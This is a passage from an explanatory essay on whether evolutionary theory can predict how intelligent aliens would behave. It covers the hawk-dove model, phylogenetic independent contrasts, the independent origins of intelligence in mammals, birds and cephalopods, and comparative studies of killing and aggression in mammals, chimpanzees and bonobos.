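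Mariscal contrasts this with the claim that all life stores inherited information digitally, in separate units like letters. If we photocopy a poem and keep photocopying the latest copy, specks build up until nobody can read it. A system that copies separate letters can avoid this buildup. Because the argument doesn't depend on anything that happened on Earth, Mariscal expects it to apply elsewhere. By his test, a general claim applies only as widely as the most local fact needed to justify it.

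Some evolutionary biologists have used natural selection in a similar way to predict what complex aliens would be like. Natural selection occurs wherever things copy themselves, the copies inherit variations, and those variations affect how many copies each one makes. It is the only process we know of that can produce parts that seem designed for a purpose when there is no designer. An alien with such parts must therefore have evolved by natural selection or been built by something that did.

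A complex body needs many parts that work towards the same end, but natural selection favours parts that copy themselves at the expense of others. The biologists therefore argue that complex aliens must have some way of removing almost all conflict between their parts. The most likely way is a bottleneck, in which each new generation starts from a very small unit, such as a fertilised egg, so that the parts stay closely related. They expect complex aliens to have gone through major transitions, as our own ancestors did, with something to align the interests of the parts at every level.

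This argument relies partly on Earth's history, because the largest increases in complexity here came from those transitions. It also predicts harmony only within a body, so even if it is right, we can infer little from it about how aliens would treat each other or us.

### Cleland's answer

Cleland objects that a theory based on one example has the same weakness as the example. She compares biologists to alchemists who called several liquids "water", including solutions of nitric acid, because they were all clear and could dissolve things. Studying what these liquids had in common could not have revealed what water is, because that depends on its molecules. Reproduction and natural selection might be equally poor guides to the nature of life.

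In *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (Primordial Scoop, 2021), Cleland's opponents proposed a theory based on reproduction with errors that offspring can inherit. Replying to the chemist Steven Benner in *Thoughts on Benner's "Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method"* (Primordial Scoop, 2022), Cleland calls his version vague and questions whether it can explain how living things sustain themselves for long periods.

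According to Mariscal, Cleland also doubts that Darwinian evolution is universal. Early microbes passed genes freely between lineages, and she argues that competition developed only later. If so, competition might be one more product of Earth's history. Mariscal replies that evolution doesn't require competition in Cleland's sense, because organisms that help one another also evolve. Gene sharing might change how evolution works, but it doesn't show that life could exist without evolution.

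Cleland's doubts apply more strongly to microbes than to aliens that build telescopes. Such aliens would have complicated, useful organs, and natural selection is the only process we know of that could have produced those organs, or produced the aliens' makers if the aliens were themselves built. There could still be another process that we haven't thought of.

### Sorting the claims about conflict

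We can apply Mariscal's test to arguments about aggression, power-seeking and cooperation by asking which parts follow from scarcity and conflicting interests, and which depend on facts about Earth's animals.

Scarcity passes the test easily. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If its descendants kept doubling, they would outweigh Earth after about 133 generations, or 20 days at the rate in Lenski's flasks. No planet can support such growth, so living things that multiply will eventually run short of something unless predators, disease or their own restraint stops them first.

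But scarcity need not lead to fighting. Lenski's bacteria can compete simply by growing faster. The hawk–dove game, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in the 1970s, shows what else matters. Two animals meet over something worth *V*. A "hawk" always fights for it, and the loser of a fight between hawks suffers an injury that costs *C*. A "dove" gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. If a share *h* of the population are hawks, the average results are:

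- for a hawk, *h*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *h*)*V*
- for a dove, (1 − *h*)*V*/2

These are equal when *h* = *V*/*C*. If the prize (*V*) is worth 2 and an injury (*C*) subtracts 10, the population settles at 20% hawks, and only 4% of meetings become fights. If *V* is greater than *C*, everyone becomes a hawk.

The animals could also avoid fighting by following a convention, such as letting whoever arrived first keep the prize. If an injury would harm an animal more than the prize would benefit it, no animal gains by breaking this convention once all the others follow it. The opposite convention, that the newcomer takes the prize, is just as stable in the model. The same problem can thus have several solutions, and accidents may decide which one a species adopts, so Beatty's point applies to conflict too.

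The main arguments divide as follows:

| Subject | What theory supports wherever its conditions hold | What depends on Earth's animals |
|---|---|---|
| Killing neighbours | Attacking pays when the gain exceeds the risk of injury times the harm | Chimpanzees travel in parties of changing size and sometimes catch a neighbour alone |
| Arms races | When success is relative, one side's improvement puts pressure on its rivals | Competition between groups enlarged the human brain |
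| Power-seeking | Having more options helps an agent achieve many different goals, if they don't cost too much | Some animals that live in hierarchies want high rank |
| Cooperation | Helping can spread when it benefits relatives or partners who will return the help | Early humans foraged together, shared childcare and developed language |

The power-seeking entry depends less on scarcity than the other entries do, because even an agent with no rivals could benefit from more options. Scarcity matters when two agents need the same thing and there isn't enough for both.

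Everything in the middle column is conditional, so it can help us work out what a species would do once we know its circumstances, but not how common those circumstances are. Hawking's warning and the hope of friendly aliens therefore both still depend on guesses about what visitors would want from us. The sceptics are right that neither theory nor a single history can show how often intelligent beings are dangerous.

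However, some items in the right-hand column are less local than others. Mariscal notes that live birth has evolved in nearly 50 separate lineages, so it is unlikely to be an accident of any one lineage. Whether the same is true of intelligence depends on how many times it evolved independently.

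## How many times intelligence evolved independently

Counting intelligent species would overstate the number of separate origins, because close relatives such as chimpanzees and bonobos probably inherited most of their intelligence from a common ancestor. Even with methods that account for shared ancestry, biologists can count one evolutionary event as many.

### Forty species and one event

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagined forty species in two clades of twenty, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The clades had separated long ago, but the species within each were fairly close relatives. Felsenstein let two traits change at random, independently of each other, and plotted one against the other. A standard test found a significant relationship across the forty species, although there was none within either clade. It appeared because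 the clades had drifted apart in both traits. Two averages always lie on a straight line, so the gap between them couldn't show that the traits were connected. Felsenstein estimated that the plot contained "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points.

A version with yes-or-no traits shows how large the error can be. Suppose that all twenty species in one clade are intelligent and aggressive, and all twenty in the other are neither. If the species were independent, the chance that the aggressive species would exactly match the intelligent ones by coincidence would be 1 in about 138 billion, because there are that many ways to pick twenty species out of forty. But if each species inherited both traits from the founder of its clade, only the two founders are independent cases, and the chance that the aggressive founder was also the intelligent one is 1/2.

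Felsenstein's solution, independent contrasts, compares close relatives. The difference between two sister species, called a contrast, depends only on what has happened since they split, so contrasts from separate pairs are independent. The method then replaces each pair with its average and compares the averages, working down the tree until *n* species have produced *n* − 1 contrasts. Lineages that have been apart for longer should differ more, so the method divides each contrast by the spread expected for that length of time.

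In an invented example, species A has a brain size of 10 and an aggression score of 5, B has 12 and 4, C has 20 and 9, and D has 22 and 8. A and B split two million years ago, as did C and D. The ancestors of the two pairs split from each other ten million years ago.

| Comparison | Brain size | Aggression | Expected spread | Scaled contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +2 | −1 | √(2 + 2) = 2 | +1, −0.5 |
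| D minus C | +2 | −1 | √(2 + 2) = 2 | +1, −0.5 |
| Average of C and D minus average of A and B | +10 | +4 | √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24 | +2.36, +0.94 |

Each 9 in the last row is the eight million years between the two splits, plus one for the error in estimating an ancestor from the average of its living descendants. The correlation between brain size and aggression is 0.90 when the four species are treated as separate points, but 0.38 when the contrasts are used. In both pairs of close relatives, the species with the larger brain is less aggressive.

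Felsenstein noted an exception for traits that respond almost instantly to present conditions. Ancestry has no lasting effect on such traits, so related species can count as separate cases. Some aggressive behaviour may come close to this, since animals can fight more when food is short, but brain size can't change that quickly.

### When the correction fails

The method of independent contrasts assumes that traits drift at a steady rate. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, simulated two unrelated traits that drifted steadily except for one sudden jump in both, on the branch leading to one of two clades. The larger the jump, the more often the method reported a significant relationship, because one large contrast can outweigh the others. If the two pairs among the four invented species differed by 100 in brain size and 40 in aggression,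 the correlation between the contrasts would rise to 0.99, even though the larger-brained species in each pair would still be the less aggressive one.

A similar problem affected a real study of 22 lizard species, which linked muscle type to how lizards escape predators. Uyeda and colleagues found that part of this pattern came from a single change in the ancestor of the horned lizards, which are unusual in many ways. The original conclusion still held, but there was less evidence for it than there had seemed to be.

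Yes-or-no traits are just as troublesome, as Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015. Fur and the distinctive middle ear bones of mammals each appeared once, early in the history of mammals, and thousands of species inherited both. Yet the most widely used test finds strong evidence that such traits evolve together. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022) confirmed this in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, using simulated trees of 100 species. When every species in one clade had both traits and every other species had neither, the model in which the traits were linked received about 93% of the support on average. It received more than 99.9% when one trait arose once and the other was then gained and lost only within the clade that inherited the first.

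Boyko and Beaulieu greatly reduced false support for a link between two traits by adding models in which evolution speeds up or slows down for reasons unrelated to either trait. This makes the test fairer, but a single evolutionary event is still only one independent observation, whatever statistical method is used.

Human traits present the same problem. Advanced technology, full language, organised war and trade between strangers all appeared on one branch of the evolutionary tree, along with upright walking and sparse body hair. Nobody thinks sparse body hair leads to advanced technology, and the fact that war and technology occur together in humans is no better evidence that they are connected. An argument connecting them has to rely on a mechanism or on other lineages.

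### The candidates

Researchers most often compare humans with animals from about six groups. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes most of the bird and octopus feats listed in the table below.

| Lineage | Last shared an ancestor with humans | Some abilities | How they live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Roughly 7 million years ago for chimpanzees, 14 million for orangutans | Make tools and work out what others are trying to do | Mostly in groups, though orangutans live largely alone |
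| Whales and dolphins | About 90 million years ago | Learn sounds from one another; some dolphins use sponges to protect their snouts while foraging | Many species live in groups |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Recognise many individuals and work together to pull in food | Females in family groups, adult males alone or in looser groups |
| Crows, ravens and jays | About 320 million years ago | Ravens plan ahead; crows count and use tools | Mostly in pairs, families or flocks |
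| Parrots | About 320 million years ago | Cockatoos open rubbish bins; an African grey named Alex counted and identified objects | Mostly in pairs within flocks |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | More than 500 million years ago | Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and carry shells as shields | Mostly alone, though some squid form schools |

Other apes provide the least evidence about separate origins of intelligence. Our common ancestor with chimpanzees was probably already intelligent for a mammal, so humans and other apes count as a single origin, with a further increase in intelligence on the human branch.

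The common ancestor of humans, whales and elephants lived alongside the dinosaurs and had a small brain. Large brains therefore evolved separately in the three groups, but all three started with traits common to all mammals. Mammals have a neocortex with a broadly similar layout, usually in six layers, and they feed their young on milk, so even the least sociable mammals depend on their mothers early in life.

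Crows and parrots are also more closely related than the table suggests. Crows are songbirds, and parrots are among the songbirds' closest relatives. Many other songbirds show less impressive abilities, which suggests that some of crows' abilities evolved separately from those of parrots. But both groups may have built on a brain inherited from their common ancestor.

### Two ways to build a forebrain

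Birds have no layered neocortex, so early-twentieth-century anatomists concluded that most of their behaviour was reflex. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the dorsal ventricular ridge, part of the bird forebrain, has circuits much like those of the neocortex. He argued that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. The anatomist Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different regions, which suggested separate origins. The dispute continued for decades, with Karten's supporters studying adult circuits and Puelles's studying embryos.

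Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in chicks, geckos and mice. In both birds and mammals, one set of neurons receives information from the senses, a second combines it, and a third sends the result to the rest of the brain. But the receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge and after other neurons in the mouse. The two circuits also come from different parts of the embryo. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits evolved separately and became alike because they do similar work.

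Bird and mammal brains share some older features. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, with mammals and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged in most of the regions they compared. In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells. Some of these stretches were similar in chickens, mice and humans.

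Experts disagreed about whether the results supported Puelles or Karten. Quanta Magazine reports that the neuroscientist Maria Tosches sided with Puelles, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the results fitted Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on two of the studies, said both men had been right.

However that dispute is resolved, the studies don't show how many times birds became as clever as crows. Chickens and mice are not the most intelligent members of their groups, and the circuits in question are basic to bird and mammal brains. The studies therefore support only a separate origin for the circuits that crows later used. A simpler reason to think that birds and mammals became intelligent separately is that their common ancestor, which lived 320 million years ago, also gave rise to lizards and tortoises. If that ancestor had been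 as clever as a crow, we would expect more of its descendants to be.

### A test on solitary animals

Octopuses and their relatives are the most distant candidates. Most live alone, care little or not at all for their young, and die after breeding once. They have no stable groups to manage, yet some octopuses have more than 500 million neurons, compared with about 70 million in a laboratory mouse, according to The Scientist's *What Scientists Learned by Putting Octopuses in MRI Machines*.

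The Cultural Brain Hypothesis, a possible explanation for human brain growth, comes from a model in which a brain uses energy but stores useful knowledge. Unexpectedly, the model also produced large brains in animals that learn only by trial and error. This should happen where food is plentiful but takes skill to get, so that learning can bring in enough food to fuel a large brain. Brain size in such animals should depend on their surroundings and be weakly, negatively or not at all related to social life.

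Basava, Bendixen and colleagues registered these predictions in advance and tested them in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026; preprint 2024). Cephalopods are the group that contains octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The researchers searched 3,933 papers and collected data on all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. Their analysis controlled for body size and for shared ancestry, using a family tree they built of those species.

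The table gives their estimates in standard deviations of log brain size. The estimate for depth is the change in log brain size when log depth increases by one standard deviation.

| Factor | Estimated effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor instead of in open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
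| Living in schools instead of alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Brains were larger in species on the seafloor and in shallow water, but not in species that formed schools. Basava and colleagues take this as support for the model, because the seafloor and shallow water generally offer more food and more kinds of living things than the deep sea and open water. Octopuses, which are mostly solitary, do not alone explain the social result, because the estimate was almost the same (−0.24) among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish.

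The evidence about habitat is stronger than the evidence about social life. The interval for schooling includes zero and some positive values, so schooling could still have a small positive effect on brain size. The eleven species that sometimes gather or tolerate neighbours had brains larger than those of solitary species by 0.37, but that interval also just includes zero. Schooling occurs only in the branch that contains squid and cuttlefish, and close relatives tend to share it, so the 79 species may provide only a few independent tests of social life. The prediction was also easy to satisfy, because only a clearly positive relationship would have contradicted it.

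The data cover about a tenth of living cephalopod species, with a single brain measurement for most of them. They also can't show whether rich habitats favour large brains or large brains let animals move into rich habitats. A smaller comparison of octopuses, *Comparative brain structure and visual processing in octopus from different habitats*, did link brain features to both habitat and whether a species was social or solitary. Measuring only whole-brain size could miss such differences.

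In *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), Dunbar and Shultz object to treating social and ecological explanations as alternatives. They argue that animals live in groups to solve ecological problems, such as avoiding predators. Managing a group takes intelligence, so a species can need a large brain for social reasons even though the original problem was ecological. On this view, many primates solve their problems together, while octopuses solve theirs individually. The cephalopod results are compatible with this view and don't show that social life was unimportant for primates.

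### Do intelligent animals need rivals or partners?

Octopuses are a counterexample to the claim that intelligence must evolve through cooperation. They learn, solve problems and use tools without teachers, allies or families. In LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026), Michael Muthukrishna, who helped create the model and led the cephalopod project, said that "there's more than one path to evolving intelligence".

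Octopuses also count against the strongest form of the rivalry argument. Humphrey's ratchet needs companions to outwit and Alexander's arms race needs coalitions, but an octopus has neither. Many predators eat soft-bodied cephalopods, however, and cephalopods have competed with fish for hundreds of millions of years. Some squid and cuttlefish also deceive others of their species when competing for mates. Intelligence may still need opponents, but they can belong to other species.

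A lineage without partners isn't necessarily peaceful. Basava and colleagues found reports of cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species, with little information about the rest, and an earlier review had found it in 34 species from a wider sample. Cannibalism is aggression, but it can be a way to get food and needn't involve any wish for rank or territory. Octopuses therefore give no support to the idea that intelligence makes animals gentle, and little to the idea that it makes them want to dominate others.

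A narrower version of the hopeful view is that only cooperative species develop advanced technology. Octopuses are consistent with this. An octopus that dies after breeding can't teach its young what it has learned, so each generation starts again. But octopuses also have short lives and live under water, where they can't light fires, so we can't tell whether a lack of cooperation is why they haven't developed advanced technology.

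### How far convergence reaches

Conway Morris made the best-known case for convergence in his 2003 book *Life's Solution*. He collected hundreds of examples of unrelated lineages evolving similar traits, from camera eyes to farming by ants, and argued that evolution has far fewer workable options than Gould's replay argument implies. He concluded that something like human intelligence was very likely to evolve on a planet like ours. Tosches makes a more limited claim in Quanta Magazine. She says there are "limited degrees of freedom" in building an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates", but describes the situation outside the vertebrates as "a wild west".

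In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell distinguishes lineages that reach the same solution because the problem requires it from lineages that reach it because they inherited the same genes and ways of developing. If shared inheritance explains the repetition, the trait might never evolve on another planet. Powell's strongest example of the first kind is brains that can form a picture of the world and act on it, which evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods (the group that includes insects) and cephalopods. He is much more doubtful about cumulative culture like ours.

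In *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, Coombs and Trestman (2024) compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages. They also found complex brains and cognition in only three groups, which were vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods such as honeybees. They attribute this largely to sharp eyes and fast, skilled movement, which made it useful to process much more information. By this count, whales, crows and humans are one case because they are all vertebrates.

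Even in these three groups, intelligence did not evolve fully independently. They all inherited neurons from early animals, along with many of the genes that control how bodies and nervous systems grow. If neurons are hard to evolve, intelligence could appear several times on Earth and still be rare elsewhere, because these lineages all started with neurons.

The biologist Geerat Vermeij gives a reason why counts of independent origins can also be too low. In a 2006 paper, he compared innovations that seem to have evolved only once with others that evolved repeatedly, and found that the apparently unique ones tended to be very old. He argued that many of them may also have evolved in other lineages, which died out and left no fossils that we can recognise. We could easily have missed other origins of intelligence in the same way, because soft-bodied animals rarely fossilise and we couldn't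 tell from even a well-preserved skull whether the animal could plan ahead.

Vermeij's argument helps Conway Morris less on technology, because we can look at living animals. None of the other groups in the table has produced a technological civilisation, although several have had large brains for millions of years. We must exclude our own lineage, because nobody would be counting if it had failed (a bias that also affects guesses about why no second technological species exists). That leaves no successes among five groups. With a uniform prior, the expected share of such lineages that develop advanced technology within a similar time is (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. If we count only birds and cephalopods as independent of us, it rises to (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, because two failures are weaker evidence than five.

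### How many cases bear on each claim

The right number of cases lies between the six groups in the table and something much smaller. Statisticians use a simple formula for observations that partly repeat one another. If *n* observations have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Six lineages are worth six if ρ is 0, three if ρ is 0.2, and about 1.7 if ρ is 0.5. Nobody knows ρ for intelligence or aggression, and it could differ between them. Since mammals share so much with one another, and crows share so much with parrots, two to four seems a reasonable range for most questions about behaviour.

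| Claim | Independent cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible problem-solving can evolve more than once | At least three, perhaps six | Mammals, birds and cephalopods became intelligent separately, and there may be several origins within mammals and birds |
| Intelligence must grow out of group life | One, which refutes it | Octopuses are intelligent and mostly solitary |
| Intelligent animals usually live in groups | Two to four | Five of the six lineages are largely social, but all five are vertebrates |
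| Intelligent animals are usually aggressive, or usually cooperative | Two to four at most | The same lineages, provided that researchers can measure their behaviour in comparable ways, including how often they kill |
| Technological species are dangerous, or kind, to others | One | Only humans qualify |
| Power is useful for many different goals | None needed | The claim rests on reasoning about goals |

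These numbers greatly affect the calculation about aggression at the start. One aggressive case favours "all intelligent lineages are aggressive" over "half are" by 2 to 1. Three independent cases, all aggressive, would favour it by 8 to 1, and six by 64 to 1. We could therefore learn a good deal about animals of roughly that intelligence from better studies of dolphins, crows and octopuses. We know of only one species that builds radio telescopes, so the ratio for such species stays at 2 to 1 unless we find another.

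## What comparisons between species show about brains, killing and cooperation

Biologists have compared how often animals fight and kill across hundreds of species, nearly all of them mammals. These comparisons offer limited evidence about whether intelligence makes animals more or less violent, because the largest studies count killings without considering brain size, and the most direct test of brain size counts mostly minor quarrels.

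### Deaths in a thousand species

In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), Gómez, Verdú and colleagues gathered causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Old Stone Age to the present. For each species, they calculated the share of documented deaths caused by members of the same species. The animal figures included infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups, and the human figures included war, murder and execution.

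Almost 40% of the species had such deaths on record. After allowing for shared ancestry, such deaths averaged 0.3% of all deaths. Killing was rare among whales, bats, rabbits and hares, but common among primates. It was also more common in social species than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in others.

Related species tended to have similar rates, so Gómez and colleagues could estimate the rate to expect in humans from our place in the family tree. The estimate is roughly a weighted average that gives close relatives more weight than distant ones. It came to 2% of deaths, about seven times the average for mammals. Using the same method, they estimated rates of about 2.3% near the origin of primates and 1.8% in the common ancestor of apes. If these figures are right, most of the increase happened tens of millions of years before the human brain grew large.

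The rate in prehistoric human remains was close to the predicted 2%. It was higher in most later periods, then fell sharply in the modern age. In societies governed by states, it was below the prediction. Human intelligence is unlikely to have risen and fallen that quickly, so the changes probably came from how people lived. Gómez and colleagues point to the state's control over the legitimate use of force. The prehistoric figures are the least certain because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, but the researchers found no sign of undercounting in periods with both skeletons and official statistics.

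Many whales and dolphins have large brains and live in groups, yet killing seems rare among them, which is hard to square with the view that intelligence brings killing. However, they spend most of their lives out of sight, so killing is probably more common in many of these species than it looks.

### Infants and adults

Wrangham objected that the study made humans look more ordinary than they are. In Live Science's *Primates, Including Humans, Are the Most Violent Animals*, he said that humans belong to a "club" of species that kill adults at an exceptionally high rate. Live Science's *Do Animals Murder Each Other?* explains that most killings among mammals are infanticides. About 20% of meerkats, for example, are killed by other meerkats, and dominant females routinely kill the pups of subordinates. Wolves, lions and spotted hyenas are among the few animals that, like humans, regularly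 kill adults of their own species.

Counting infanticide and the killing of adults together can hide a large difference between species. Imagine two species in which killings make up 2% of deaths. In one, all the victims are infants killed by males that took over the group from the infants' fathers. In the other, all the victims are adults ambushed by neighbours. Only the second species does anything like war.

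In *Killing conspecific adults in mammals* (2021), three members of the team, Gómez, Verdú and González-Megías, later found records of adults being killed by their own species in 352 mammal species, about a quarter of those with information on adult deaths. Males had killed adults in 320 species and females in 133. Killing by males was more common in species whose males were larger than females or had weapons such as antlers for fighting rivals. Killing by females was recorded in 24% of species with infanticide, compared with 4% of the others. The researchers suggest that many of these females were defending their young, though competition between females could also explain the pattern.

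Neither group size nor population density helped explain these killings. Infanticide may therefore be a major reason why the 2016 study found higher rates in social species.

Most killing of adults also seems to be accidental, as when two males fight over a mate so fiercely that one dies. The researchers found records of deliberate killing in only 47 species: 24 rodents, 13 primates and 10 carnivores. Half the list consists of rodents, which counts against the idea that intelligence plays a part. Primates make up more than a quarter of the list but less than a tenth of mammal species, which might support the idea, but people have watched primates much more closely than mice.

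A lack of recorded killings is often poor evidence that a species doesn't kill. Of the 1,041 species with no known killing of adults, only 109 met the study's strictest standard, which included more than 100 documented deaths and more than two studies.

### Why "aggressive species" is a poor description

A species that quarrels often doesn't necessarily kill often. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, collected data on 100 kinds of wild, group-living primates, including humans. They separated killing from mild aggression, which covers threats, chases, blows and bites that don't endanger life, and estimated how closely different types of aggression had evolved together. A correlation of 1 would mean that two types always rose and fell together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

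| Kinds of aggression | Estimated correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Killing adults of other groups, and killing adults of one's own | 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.87 |
| Killing adults of one's own group, and infanticide | 0.48 | −0.02 to 0.84 |
| Killing adults of other groups, and infanticide | 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.83 |
| Mild aggression within groups, and killing adults of one's own group | 0.09 | −0.54 to 0.67 |
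| Mild aggression between groups, and killing adults of other groups | −0.01 | −0.59 to 0.55 |
| Mild aggression within groups, and mild aggression between groups | −0.14 | −0.72 to 0.52 |

The three kinds of killing were moderately related to each other, but mild aggression was barely related to any of them. The two kinds of mild aggression were also unrelated to each other. Even a correlation of 0.5 means that one trait accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

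These results make it hard to say what an "aggressive species" is. Suppose that in a year one group of monkeys has 100 chases and no killings, while another has 10 chases and one killing. If a killing counts as much as 50 chases, the first group scores 100 and the second 60. If it counts as much as 200, the second scores 210 and is more aggressive. We have no biological basis for choosing one weight over another. Anyone who argues that intelligence makes animals aggressive therefore needs to specify the kind of aggression, and evidence about one kind may not apply to another.

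The intervals for mild aggression are wide, so it could still have a fairly strong relationship with killing, in either direction. Majolo and colleagues also had too little information to compare rates of killing, so they recorded only whether each kind of killing had ever occurred in a species. A species with one known killing therefore counts the same as one that kills regularly. Long studies are more likely to catch every kind of killing, which could produce some of the correlation between the kinds.

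### Larger brains and more quarrels

Cowl and Shultz (2017) tested the link between brains and conflict most directly, in *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*. They found that conflict was less restrained in primates with larger brains, the opposite of what they had expected.

The data came from 45 wild populations of 23 species and covered only conflict between adult females. The counts included threats and attacks, but also submission and cases in which one female moved aside for another. Rates ranged from 0.009 to 2.9 events per female per hour. Brain size alone accounted for about 32% of the variation in these rates, and brain size and group size together for 47%. Species with a large neocortex relative to the rest of the brain also had more conflict.

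The result changes when we look at conflict between each pair of females. Suppose one female has 4 companions and 0.4 conflicts an hour, and another has 20 companions and 1 conflict an hour. The second has more than twice as much conflict overall, but only 0.05 conflicts an hour with each companion, compared with 0.1 for the first. Cowl and Shultz found that females in larger groups had more conflict overall but less with each companion. Larger brains were also associated with more conflict per female, but brain size had no clear relationship with conflict per pair.

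Cowl and Shultz also checked whether conflict was related to forming alliances, breaking up others' fights, deceiving companions or acting collectively. In a dozen tests of social traits, the only relationship they found was that species that acted collectively had more conflict per pair. This could easily be a coincidence, because a dozen independent tests of traits unrelated to conflict have a 46% chance of producing at least one result that strong. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that cooperative species quarrel either less or more than others.

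The link with brain size is less secure than it would be with 45 independent populations, because each species had a single figure for brain size. Several populations of chacma baboons, for instance, shared the same one. The statistical model estimated no effect of ancestry on the relationship, so it effectively treated these populations as separate cases. There were at most 23 independent brain sizes, and probably fewer because many of the species were close relatives.

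Larger-bodied species also tend to have larger brains, whether or not they are more intelligent, and they had somewhat more conflict. Cowl and Shultz defend their measures by pointing out that both total brain size and the relative size of the neocortex are associated with better performance in laboratory tests, more tool use and more learning from others. The neocortex result is also harder to explain by body size alone.

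Even if the link is real, it could have arisen in at least three ways. Cowl and Shultz suggest that competition favoured larger brains, which would fit Humphrey's account of outwitting companions. But cleverer animals might instead find more opportunities to compete, or a third factor could cause both. Ripe fruit, for example, is worth fighting over and takes skill to find, and earlier studies linked diet to brain size in primates. Comparing living species at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

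None of them would show much about killing, because most of the conflict in this study was mild, and in Majolo and colleagues' data mild aggression was a poor predictor of whether a species kills.

### A near-matched pair

Comparisons across many species are hard to interpret because the species also differ in diet, body size and ancestry. Comparing chimpanzees with bonobos avoids much of this difficulty, since they are close relatives, have brains of broadly similar size, and live in communities with several adults of each sex. If intelligence largely determined how often apes kill one another, the two species should kill at similar rates.

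Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, combined records from 18 chimpanzee and 4 bonobo communities. Researchers had seen, inferred or suspected 152 killings by chimpanzees and suspected one by bonobos. Males made up 92% of the chimpanzee attackers, and about two-thirds of the killings involved members of different communities. In attacks between communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one, as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts.

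The chimpanzee records covered 426 years, counting each community separately, and the bonobo records covered 92. If we leave out suspected cases, chimpanzees killed 99 times, or 0.23 times per community each year. At that rate, bonobos would have killed about 21 times, but researchers had no firm evidence of any killings.

Wilson and colleagues found that chimpanzees killed more often in communities with more males and in denser populations. They found no link between killing and human interference, which some anthropologists had blamed because researchers fed the animals at some sites and logging or farming disturbed their forests. Chimpanzees killed most often at Ngogo in Uganda, a fairly undisturbed site where nobody had fed them, and not at all at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most.

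Chimpanzee populations also differ greatly from one another. The difference from bonobos was statistically clear for eastern chimpanzees but not for western ones. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that killing stayed rare at Taï, in West Africa, even when its communities were larger than they are now. Circumstances or local history can apparently affect killing as much as species does.

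### More fights, fewer deaths

Bonobos are not especially gentle in other ways. For *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (2024), Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues followed 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for 2,047 hours, and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, for 7,309 hours. They recorded every aggressive act involving the animal they were following.

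| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive acts involving the followed males | 521 | 654 |
| Acts per hour | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Share of acts with physical contact | 14.8% | 15.1% |
| Attacks on females by the followed males | 16 | 211 |
| Attacks by females on the followed males | 82 | 12 |
| Share of the followed males' attacks made with male allies | 1.0% | 13.2% |

Aggression was 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos as among the chimpanzees. The male bonobos attacked other males more often than the male chimpanzees did, but attacked females less often. In both species, males that used more physical aggression mated more often.

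Mouginot and colleagues suggest that alliances make fighting more dangerous for chimpanzees, because a rival may call on his allies. In the hawk–dove game, fights become rarer as they become more dangerous. If the prize is worth 2 points and an injury subtracts 5, the population settles at 40% hawks, and 16% of meetings become fights. If allies make injuries worse, so that each subtracts 10, only 20% are hawks and 4% of meetings become fights. Male chimpanzees also need one another to defend their territory, and fighting within the community can weaken that defence. On this account, cooperation between males makes fights rarer but also makes killing possible.

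Another field comparison found more physical aggression among male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, than among male bonobos at Wamba, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but a few communities can't represent a whole species. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 22 zoo groups, with 101 chimpanzees and 88 bonobos, in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*. They found no clear difference between the species in overall or physical aggression, but large differences between groups of the same species. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. Zoos reduce differences in food and surroundings, but they remove the neighbouring communities that wild chimpanzees attack, so this study has no bearing on raids.

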